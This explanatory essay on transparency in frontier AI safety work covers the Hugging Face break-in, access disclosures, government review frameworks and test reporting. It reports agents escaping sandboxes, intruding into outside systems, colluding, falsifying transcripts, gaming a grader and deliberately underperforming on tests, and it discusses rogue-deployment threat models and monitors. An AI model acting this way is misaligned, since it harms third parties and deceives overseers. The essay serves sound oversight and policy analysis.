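# Disclosure of AI model access, safety tests and incident investigations

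## What outsiders can see of an AI developer's safety work

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They test their models for dangerous abilities, decide who may use which version, and investigate cases where a model misbehaves. Most of what they learn stays inside the company unless the company releases it or a law compels it to. How much outsiders learn, and in what form, became publicly disputed in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had broken into other companies' computer systems.

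### Tests, agents and the records they leave

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. ExploitGym, for example, is a cybersecurity evaluation in which a model has to exploit a weakness in software and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. OpenAI runs evaluations like this before a release to learn what safeguards a model needs. The company ran ExploitGym without the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity, because testers learn little about what a model could do if it refuses the task.

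Such tests take place in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions away from real systems. For example, a model asked to edit a slide presentation does so on a temporary virtual computer in the cloud, where a mistake should not damage anyone's files.

An agent is a model set up to carry out a task by taking many actions with tools, such as running code. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI described an agent that, in May 2026, had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. The agent's sandbox had no internet connection, so the task was unintentionally impossible. The agent kept working on it for a long time and tried but failed to break through to the internet.

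A transcript records an agent's actions during one run and, if the developer includes it, the agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before or between its actions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to recreate a software package but found a way to reach the original and copied it. Its chain of thought included the question "Could there be a grading integrity issue" and, soon after, "We just need solve. Fine." The copy earned a high score, so someone would need the full transcript, including the chain of thought, to know that the run was not a real success and that the agent had briefly doubted what it was doing.

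Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model, often before or without a public release. In mid-2026, a small number of OpenAI staff did internal work with a research model that the company never planned to sell. A developer that publishes safety documents only when it releases a model would publish none for a model like this.

A model sold to the public can behave differently inside the company. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how prone a model was to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that this tendency could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. On that measure at least, outsiders who study the public version see better behavior than the same model can show inside the company.

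### What OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI started ExploitGym runs with tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox and without permission to contact the others. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those were probably impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks began leaving messages for one another through a shared internal service. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, the research organization METR put the number of agents on this message board at roughly 1,200. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

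The agents reached the internet, found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and got into the company's systems between July 10 and July 13. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 production machines, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for cloud accounts and staff messaging. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quoted Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appeared to be linked to the test.

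According to METR, the agents worked out how to produce the flags within hours of finding one another, but they assumed in their reasoning that the automated scorer would reject a flag obtained by cheating. They went into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. Some also tried to falsify their own transcripts, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts the researchers examined. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the effort gained them nothing. Not every agent took part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical" and left.

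Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew whose model was responsible for the attack. OpenAI, which had missed earlier warnings, traced the attack to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

### Four audiences

Well before these events, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a scheme for sharing safety information outside the companies that hold it. Several of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, itself a frontier developer. They wanted developers to learn from one another's failures and governments to see enough to make sensible rules. They sorted the information into three kinds and assigned recipients to each.

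| Kind of information | Examples | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Current and upcoming training runs, training techniques, how people use the model | Governments only |
| Risks and harms | Evaluation results, safety incidents, near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), dangerous capabilities | Governments, other developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards, monitoring, security standards, internal reviews | Governments, other developers, independent experts |

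Under the proposal by Kolt and colleagues, governments would receive the most information because they have the legal power to act on it. An incident report to competitors would describe the hazardous use but omit commercial secrets, including the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. Only developers that contribute reports would receive them, which gives each company a reason to join. Reports to competitors or experts could also omit the developer's name, though governments would normally see it. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that safety information and commercial secrets can overlap. For example, a description of how a company makes its model behave well is safety information, but it also reveals the company's training methods.

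The scheme does not include the public among its recipients. It mentions system cards, the documents that developers publish with a model to report its capabilities, tests and safeguards, only as something to pass on to governments. That choice makes sense for a secure channel between trusted parties, where the main fears are that attackers will misuse a report or rivals will profit from it. In 2026, though, outsiders learned much of what they knew about the break-ins from public posts.

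The public usually receives a system card when a model comes out, and may receive a blog post or a longer report after a serious failure. The company chooses what these documents include. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed that OpenAI had left out the instructions it gave the agents. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argued that people know about the break-ins only because the companies chose to tell them. (Hadfield was also one of the researchers behind the 2024 scheme.) This is too strong for Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion itself, announced it five days before OpenAI did, and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The argument fits Anthropic much better, because Anthropic discovered only months later, when it went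 back through its records, that its models had broken into three outside companies.

Anthropic made that search because it had read OpenAI's announcement. Other developers therefore learn from incidents, but largely through public information. The private exchange between companies that Kolt and colleagues proposed has no firm legal basis. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, notes that the European Union's rules do not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry.

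Governments receive what the law requires and whatever else companies volunteer, which so far has been patchy. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but California officials said it fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, found no US federal law that clearly requires companies to report such breakouts. They also noted that the EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounted that a White House task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately. The task force also put an official in charge of designing a process for doing so. On incidents, governments do not yet have the privileged view that the 2024 scheme gave them.

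Outside evaluators see the most, but few people get that access, and it depends on an invitation. OpenAI gave the METR and Redwood researchers about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. Their private report to the company contained over 100 raw passages of the agents' reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, and the researchers paraphrased others. The public could therefore read the researchers' conclusions but only part of the evidence.

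### Disclosure, checking and investigation

Openness in AI depends on what a company discloses, who checks whether the disclosure is accurate, and who investigates when something fails. Arguments about openness tend to merge these three questions, but a company can do well on one and badly on the others.

On August 26 OpenAI published its technical report on Hugging Face, and METR and Redwood published theirs the same day. The METR and Redwood researchers investigated what the agents did and why, mostly over a single week. They had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and the terms of their work did not cover confirming its claims or examining the company's own investigation and planned fixes. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but as an adviser OpenAI had engaged. The public therefore got a detailed disclosure and a narrow outside investigation,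 but very little independent checking of OpenAI's account.

Freedman and Hadfield focus mostly on checking. They support the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress that would license independent organizations to judge whether a developer's safety measures keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. This is a form of audit, a planned outside check that takes place whether or not anything has gone wrong. Its advantage over an incident investigation is that it would cover companies with no known failures.

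*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) questions whether the field is ready for outside audits. Cotra, one of the METR researchers who had worked on the Hugging Face case, wrote that companies do not yet make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. On this view, an auditor would have little to hold a company to, so the evidence itself has to be made public first. This seems right for claims about how a model is disposed to behave, but it has less force for facts about what a company did. For example, OpenAI has said that the monitors it uses to read chains of thought were not running on the evaluations in question, and an auditor with access to its logs could confirm that today.

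After the incident, METR urged companies to log misbehavior systematically and investigate the worst cases more deeply, the news site The Decoder reported. Investigators would examine what "motives" drove the behavior and how training produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out these investigations, or at least review them. GovAI proposes making independent investigation compulsory for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which EU rules do not do.

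The account of the agents' motive changed as people read more of the records. In its first public notice, published in July a day after it identified its own agents, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions. By late August, the company still called the search for solutions a primary driver, but added that many agents already had the flag and were preoccupied with the scorer. METR and Redwood, working from the transcripts, concluded that the scorer was the main reason for the attack. The July notice was prompt and, as far as anyone has shown, sincere. An auditor who compared it with what the company knew at the time might well have passed it.

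## Disclosing which models are in use and who has access to them

Outsiders can't check a developer's account of a model unless they know the model exists. System cards come too late for a model that is still internal, as one of the two OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face break-in was. An access disclosure would fill that gap by stating which models a developer is running, who can use each one, and on what terms.

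### What a useful disclosure contains

The disclosure starts with the fact that a model exists and the date the company began using it internally. The date shows how long the company has relied on a model that outsiders may never have examined. The disclosure then covers what the company uses the model for. "Research" is too vague, because a model that helps a few engineers draft code poses less risk than one that runs experiments overnight on the company's servers.

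The disclosure should also list which safeguards are off, and for which uses. After the Hugging Face incident, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) repeated Stephen Casper's question about how much the models' safeguards differed from those on the public versions. Casper also asked whether these models were "helpful-only", meaning that developers had trained them to follow instructions but not to refuse dangerous ones.

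The remaining entries cover business partners, governments and evaluators outside the company. The table shows a completed disclosure for an invented model, Model K, which a company used internally from March and began selling with extra filters on June 1.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Internal use began | March 3 |
| Uses | Writing and reviewing code, running experiments, cybersecurity evaluations |
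| Safeguards off | Filters against high-risk cyber activity, during cybersecurity evaluations only |
| Governments | One US agency, from April 6 |
| Partners | Two software companies, from May 6, to find flaws in their own products |
| Evaluator A | Public version through the public interface, June 1 to June 8; filters on; final answers only |
| Evaluator B | Internal version, April 10 to May 22; filters off; full chain of thought; written answers about internal use; company approves any non-public evidence before publication |

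The company could truthfully write that either evaluator "had access to Model K". Evaluator A could learn whether a customer can get dangerous help despite the filters, but not what the model does without them or what its reasoning looked like when it cheated on a task. Test results can differ greatly depending on the type of access, as OpenAI found when it tested a model with and without the public product's instructions and software.

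However, Evaluator A has the advantage of needing nobody's permission, so it can publish whatever it finds, while Evaluator B can publish only what the company's terms allow.

Existing labels do not show what access an evaluator had. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluations and marks twelve as partnerships with the developer and three as having no company involvement. Those three tested Chinese models that anyone can download. The "partnership" label does not show how long METR had a model or whether METR could read the chain of thought, so readers have to look for that in each evaluation's report.

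### Why internal models matter

Arnold and Llerena expect frontier developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models. They also expect that the models a company uses internally will usually be more capable than those it sells, and may run with fewer safeguards, especially in tests of a model's limits. The capability gap could widen if companies hold back models with dangerous uses or use AI to speed up their own research. Outsiders who judge AI by the public products would then have an increasingly outdated understanding of what it can do.

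The Hugging Face break-in involved an unreleased model that OpenAI ran with its cyber filters off. Internal models also do a good deal of ordinary work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, described agents doing significant engineering inside AI companies. Where progress is easy to verify, they completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. METR found them much weaker at strategic judgment and stealth.

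A sensible rule would require public notice of an internal model only if it clearly exceeds the company's public models on dangerous capabilities, or if staff use it widely with major safeguards off. Developers produce many intermediate versions in training, and most of them are probably worse than the product on sale. A duty to list them all would make the few that matter hard to find.

### California's confidential summaries

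California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, already covers companies' internal use of AI models. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that one of its requirements is for a company to publish a framework that includes how it governs the internal use of its frontier models. The framework need not reveal which models the company uses internally.

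The second duty is more specific, but its results are confidential. According to the bill's digest in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, a large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says the summaries are due every three months, though the law also lets a developer set another reasonable schedule. Amendments removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosures and made them confidential summaries for the state, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025).

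The law, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and exempts them from the state's public records act. The office and the attorney general may pass on reports from employees and reports of critical safety incidents (events that frontier developers must by law report) to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. That clause does not mention the internal-use summaries. The omission is not an outright ban on sharing them, but combined with the need-to-know rule it leaves officials little room to do so. From 2027 the office must also produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information, but only about incidents.

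A worrying summary could therefore stay with a few people at a state emergency agency. Arnold and Llerena call the restrictions on sharing in some state laws confusing. If an internal model raises a national security problem, the federal government will probably have to handle it, because states often lack the expertise and authority. Arnold and Llerena would also let states share the information with their own governors and legislators, and they want the United States to exchange selected information with close allies.

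The phrase "any assessment" is another weakness. A company that has not made an assessment has nothing to summarize, and a shallow assessment produces a reassuring summary. Arnold and Llerena warn that this kind of reporting duty rewards companies for doing less thorough assessments unless the law also sets minimum requirements for them. The published framework gives some protection, because a company that promises in it to assess internal use must do so. However, each company writes its own framework.

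### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which shows how outsiders can study companies' internal models without the companies making everything public. For the work, which METR did in February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how the company used those models. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026), which advised METR, says it helped negotiate the agreements, so the access was voluntary and governed by contract rather than ordered by a regulator.

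METR organized the inquiry around means, motive and opportunity, asking what harmful actions agents inside a company could take, why they might try, and whether the company's safeguards would stop them. The companies answered questionnaires about how they used and monitored agents and whether they had trained the models' reasoning to look legible. METR ran six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenge tasks. It also studied a catalogue of incidents, including some that the companies had reported to it privately. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's agents for severe misbehavior.

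METR then wrote each company a private report. According to METR's announcement, reposted in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the participants could read these reports and approve which non-public evidence METR used in its public report. METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic give it free access to models.

METR publicly concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had both the means and the motive for a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents works on its own without people's approval or even their knowledge. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The break-in at Hugging Face, about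 seven weeks after publication, fits that warning reasonably well, although OpenAI had started those agents itself and set their task.

Company approval is the weakest part of the design. A company can hold back an embarrassing fact by calling it confidential, and readers of the public report cannot tell that anything is missing. METR also had to take some of the companies' statements about training largely on trust. But the four competitors probably would not have handed over this much without a veto. METR wrote that the breadth of access let it bound the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. If so, the public got a better-founded conclusion, though one it is less able to check.

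Companies usually assess one model when they release it publicly. METR instead assessed whatever models the companies were running during a fixed period, including ones that nobody plans to sell. It considers this approach more promising for risks from misaligned agents, and it ran a second exercise from August to October 2026.

### Government access and the framework nobody published

The US government has also obtained early access to models, with much less explanation. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump's executive order of June 2, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing "covered frontier models". A classified benchmarking process would set the threshold for that label. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other "trusted partners", and would help the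 government choose those partners. The order ruled out using these provisions to create a mandatory licensing system.

Ten days later the government took a far more forceful step. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within ninety minutes, according to the nonprofit Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). The department relied on an export-control power it had never used to control access to an AI model. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5.

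Access to Mythos 5 returned first for a limited group of trusted partners that government agencies had designated. Neither the names nor the selection criteria became public. On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models. Customers could see that the models had become unavailable, but they could not find out which organizations, perhaps including their competitors, had regained access before them.

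In late June the government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had preemptively asked an American AI company to restrict a launch. OpenAI released the model more widely on July 9. Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). That statement supplies one item an access disclosure would include, and Google evidently saw no great danger in publishing it.

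The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The events of June partly support this, since any developer could see what had happened to Anthropic. But the Commerce Department acted under export-control law, before the framework existed, so the episode is good evidence of the government's leverage over developers but weaker evidence of how the framework operates.

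The administration completed the framework around August 1 and declined to publish it. An unnamed official conceded that the framework was unclassified but told reporters that this did not oblige the White House to "broadcast" it. Staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went through it at a meeting in Washington on August 4.

The public knows about the framework's contents mainly through people briefed on that meeting, whom Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited. By their account, the framework applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, models would be kept in high-security environments with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. If that is right,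 the review could miss a model that a company uses heavily but never intends to sell. The logs would contain much of the information needed to disclose who has access, but no one outside the review would see them.

Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The complaint expressly excluded the classified benchmarks and thresholds. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. The government released 132 pages that month, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that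 they revealed the framework only "very partly".

The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. The government refused that too on October 30, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) examined the refusal letter and its index, which describes each withheld record without revealing it. The government had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. One was the seven-page framework, dated July 31. Another, a draft executive order from May, was the only record the government cited on its legal authority. The other 28 were emails and one letter telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before release.

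The government gave several grounds, including national security, commercial confidentiality and a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. The national security ground is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, because that exemption covers only properly classified records. Perhaps officials classified the framework later, or the remark was imprecise. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's claims.

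Federal testers have become less open too. Officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing unit, to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out the June order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*.

### Objections and narrower forms of disclosure

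Security is a serious reason for withholding some of this information. Even *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, which argues for transparency about non-public models, acknowledges that this sometimes trades off against security. A foreign intelligence service would want to know which unreleased model is worth stealing and where the company keeps it. Hackers could use a list of power companies and hospitals that are testing a model on their own unpatched software. These dangers justify withholding locations and some partners' names. They are a much weaker reason to withhold the model's existence or the procedure for choosing partners, and hardly a reason to withhold a set of rules that the White House has already gone through with several competing companies.

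Commercial secrecy is another objection. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR itself accepts that disclosure could leak competitive information or discourage developers from looking for risks. Kolt and colleagues likewise reserved details of current training runs for governments. The government made a related point about trusted partners, whose names it said it had derived from confidential customer lists.

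Secrecy also distorts competition. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reported complaints from smaller developers that do not know the thresholds or who gets early access. A company that does not know the criteria cannot try to meet them or challenge a decision to favor a rival.

Disclosure might also add to the pressure to race. If a company announced that it had an internal model well ahead of anything on the market, its rivals might cut their testing short to catch up. The strength of this effect is uncertain, since competitors already learn a good deal through hiring and gossip, and it depends mostly on what the company reveals about capability. A company could disclose that it is using a model internally with its cyber filters off without publishing any benchmark scores.

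Delaying disclosure would address much of this concern. A company could publish an internal model's start date, uses and missing safeguards three or six months later, when the information would be less useful to rivals. But the public would then learn of a dangerous period after it had ended, and at the current pace of releases, a six-month-old notice might describe a model the company has already replaced. Delay therefore works better for the public version of a disclosure than for the regulator's version.

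Aggregate figures can inform the public without naming the organizations involved. The index in the Protect Democracy case, for example, shows that the government sent 28 messages about trusted partners between June 25 and September 17, but it does not identify the partners. The administration could publish a similar count every quarter, broken down by type of organization, at little apparent risk. Aggregation is less effective at concealing developers' identities because there are so few of them. With only four companies in the pool, as in METR's exercise, readers may guess which one an anonymous finding describes, or wrongly suspect all four.

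Confidential notice can include the most detail, provided the recipient can use it. Arnold and Llerena favor periodic reports on non-public models, with clear confidentiality rules, expert staff to read the reports and a right to pass them to officials who can act. California has periodic reports and confidentiality, but it has not clearly given its officials the right to pass on the internal-use summaries. Adding these summaries to the list of reports the state may send to the federal government would be a small amendment and would not require companies to publish anything.

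## Publishing the results of safety tests

Many safety test results in a system card are percentages, such as how often the model answered dangerous questions correctly or broke a rule. Readers can't interpret these percentages unless they know how the developer ran the tests.

In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its new model o3 had scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the same as the older o1. In OpenAI's version of the test, the model picked one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that the original version may have been too easy to distinguish between two strong models. Anyone who saw only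 the identical scores could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

### What a test report should contain

A report should start with the purpose of the test. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends stating which risk the test addresses and what kind of user it represents. A test that imitates a typical customer reveals little about what a skilled attacker could achieve.

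The report should then identify the tested version of the model, because developers often test a model before they finish training it. METR (2026), for instance, tested an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and dated its observations September 23, nearly seven weeks before the release. If the released version is different, the developer should estimate how much more capable it is.

Readers also need to know which safeguards were on during a test. A low score on a hacking test could mean that the model lacks the skill, or only that a filter stopped it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for another model, Claude Opus 5.5, says that the company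 tested the model as an agent without the additional safeguards it applies in its products. To measure how well the model could run a covert influence campaign, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training.

A model's score can change with the tools it has, the amount of text it may generate and the number of attempts it gets. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that giving an agent a missing tool often improves its performance by more than 10%, and that cybersecurity agents keep improving as testers let them generate more text. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20, so a developer could truthfully report either number.

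A test score can understate or overstate what a model can do. Kirgis and colleagues describe a scoring bug that understated one Claude model's performance by 16%, and tests that count a refusal as a failure, which makes a model that refuses a task look unable to do it. They also describe agents that got high scores by finding the answers online or by changing the code that graded them. Readers can't detect these problems from a pass rate, so the developer should also report how many transcripts people or software checked and what the checks found.

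A human baseline, the score that people get on the same test, helps readers interpret a model's score. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemistry and biology scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of these comparisons gives the model an advantage, because the experts took a harder version of the test.

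Developers should also list the tests they abandoned or could not finish, with the reasons. Otherwise a company could run ten tests and publish the seven that went well.

Models sometimes suspect that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. In one transcript that Kirgis and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that a high score on physics questions would get it penalized, so it should deliberately answer some incorrectly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses how dangerous the company's models are, acknowledges as a limitation that awareness of being tested may be more common than Anthropic believes. A test report should therefore state the share of transcripts in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test, and whether it behaved better in those transcripts than in the rest.

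Finally, the developer should state what result would have stopped or delayed the release. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biological risk, which concerns novel weapons. In one exercise, expert teams used the model to write reports, and graders scored no report above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. However, the graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but complained that the company had not made clear what higher number would have changed it.

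A numerical threshold is easier to dispute because outsiders know what they are disagreeing about, even if they can't agree on who is right. Anthropic wrote in its September system card that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of its development work. METR later estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz cited that estimate when he objected to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research.

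The table shows a report on one test of Model K, the invented model from the previous section.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To see whether the model leaves its sandbox when that would make a task easier |
| Version | Snapshot of May 12; the version released on June 1 had two more weeks of training |
| Safeguards | Cyber filters off; monitor on, but unable to block actions |
| Tools and effort | Command line and code editor; up to four hours per trial |
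| Attempts | 300 scenarios, one attempt each |
| Scoring | Automated; two employees read 60 transcripts and agreed with the score on all of them |
| Human baseline | None, because the test measures conduct and not skill |
| Abandoned trials | 12 further scenarios, which crashed before the model could act |
| Suspicion of a test | The model mentioned a possible test in 81 trials |
| Result | The model left the sandbox in 0 of 300 trials |
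| Condition for delaying release | Any exit that reaches an outside system; the company chose this before the test |

### Reporting standards

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard with 28 criteria that cover most of these items. It applies to benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, though McCaslin and colleagues expect it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity and other fields. Graders give a report full, half or no credit on each criterion. For full credit on thresholds, a developer must state which scores would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. In one example, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the score science undergraduates get, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would lead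 to more testing.

Some details of safety tests could help an attacker. STREAM lets a developer leave these out of the public report if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body vouches for them in the report. The Canadian institute takes a similar position. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, summarizes this position as maximum transparency with "selective disclosure", which means withholding things such as hazardous datasets and methods for getting around safeguards.

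Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three model reports from spring 2025, which were among the most detailed of the time but predated the standard. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for its best-documented test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report met 5 of 19. None of them included an example question, a full account of how the developer drew out the model's best performance, or a concrete example of a result that would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong. The companies had different strengths, so each could have improved its report considerably by copying the others. For example, Google was the only one to give confidence intervals for the virology test, but it left out the human scores that the other two reported.

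The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside testing organizations, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in third-party evaluations. Readers need to know about the relationship between tester and company to judge how independent an evaluation was. In the summary of its Mythos 5.2 test, for example, METR disclosed that it had worked unpaid, through the model's API and with some information from Anthropic, and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it.

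Governments have also published guidance through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The network's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends scoring every model in the same way, but allows testers to use different prompts for different models to find the best each can do. It doesn't cover tests of agents or tests of how a model tends to behave, which are the tests most relevant to the break-ins of 2026.

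### How much a clean result proves

Model K never left its sandbox in 300 trials, but its true failure rate could still be about 1%. If the trials are independent and a model fails each one with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in 300 trials is (1 − *p*)^300. For a failure rate of 1%, this is 0.99^300, or about 0.049, so such a model would complete the whole test without a failure roughly one time in twenty.

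The upper limit at 95% confidence is the failure rate *p* for which (1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, or 0.99%. Any higher rate would have produced no failures in 300 trials less than 5% of the time. A common shortcut, the rule of three, puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* trials with no failures. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 trials with no failures.

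Small failure rates matter when people use a model heavily. A model that leaves its sandbox on 0.1% of tasks has a 74% chance of completing 300 test trials without leaving it, but it would leave about 1,000 times in a million tasks.

The calculation also depends on the trials being independent. Suppose the company had instead run 30 scenarios ten times each. If the model nearly always does the same thing when a scenario is repeated, the test gives little more information than 30 trials, and the upper limit rises to about 9.5%. A cautious reader might also exclude the 81 trials in which Model K mentioned that it might be in a test. That leaves 219 trials and a limit of about 1.4%, and even this assumes that the model says so whenever it suspects a test.

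### Comparing Anthropic's sandbox figures

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported the results of a test that Anthropic published in November 2026. Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

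The difference between 39% and 3.1% is almost certainly not due to chance. Even with only 100 scenarios per model, 39 failures would suggest a true rate of about 29% to 49%, and 3 failures a rate of about 0.6% to 8.5%. Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 differ by only 0.2 percentage points, and Anthropic would need roughly 60,000 independent scenarios per model to distinguish that gap from random variation. Until Anthropic shows otherwise, readers should treat those two models as equal on this test.

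A large difference can still have several causes. If Anthropic ran the same scenarios on each model, with the same tools, time limits and weaknesses in the sandbox, then Mythos 5.2 probably does behave better in this setting. If the company changed the scenarios between models, the two percentages may measure different things. If it trained the newer model on these scenarios, or close copies of them, the model may have learned to behave well in them without becoming much more careful elsewhere.

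The unit of measurement also needs explaining. "3.1% of scenarios" could refer to a single attempt at each scenario, or to scenarios in which the model broke out at least once in several attempts. If 3.1% is the rate for a single attempt, an agent has about a 47% chance of breaking out at least once in 20 similar scenarios. Readers would also want to know how serious the failures were, since opening a stray file and using somebody's password both count as failures.

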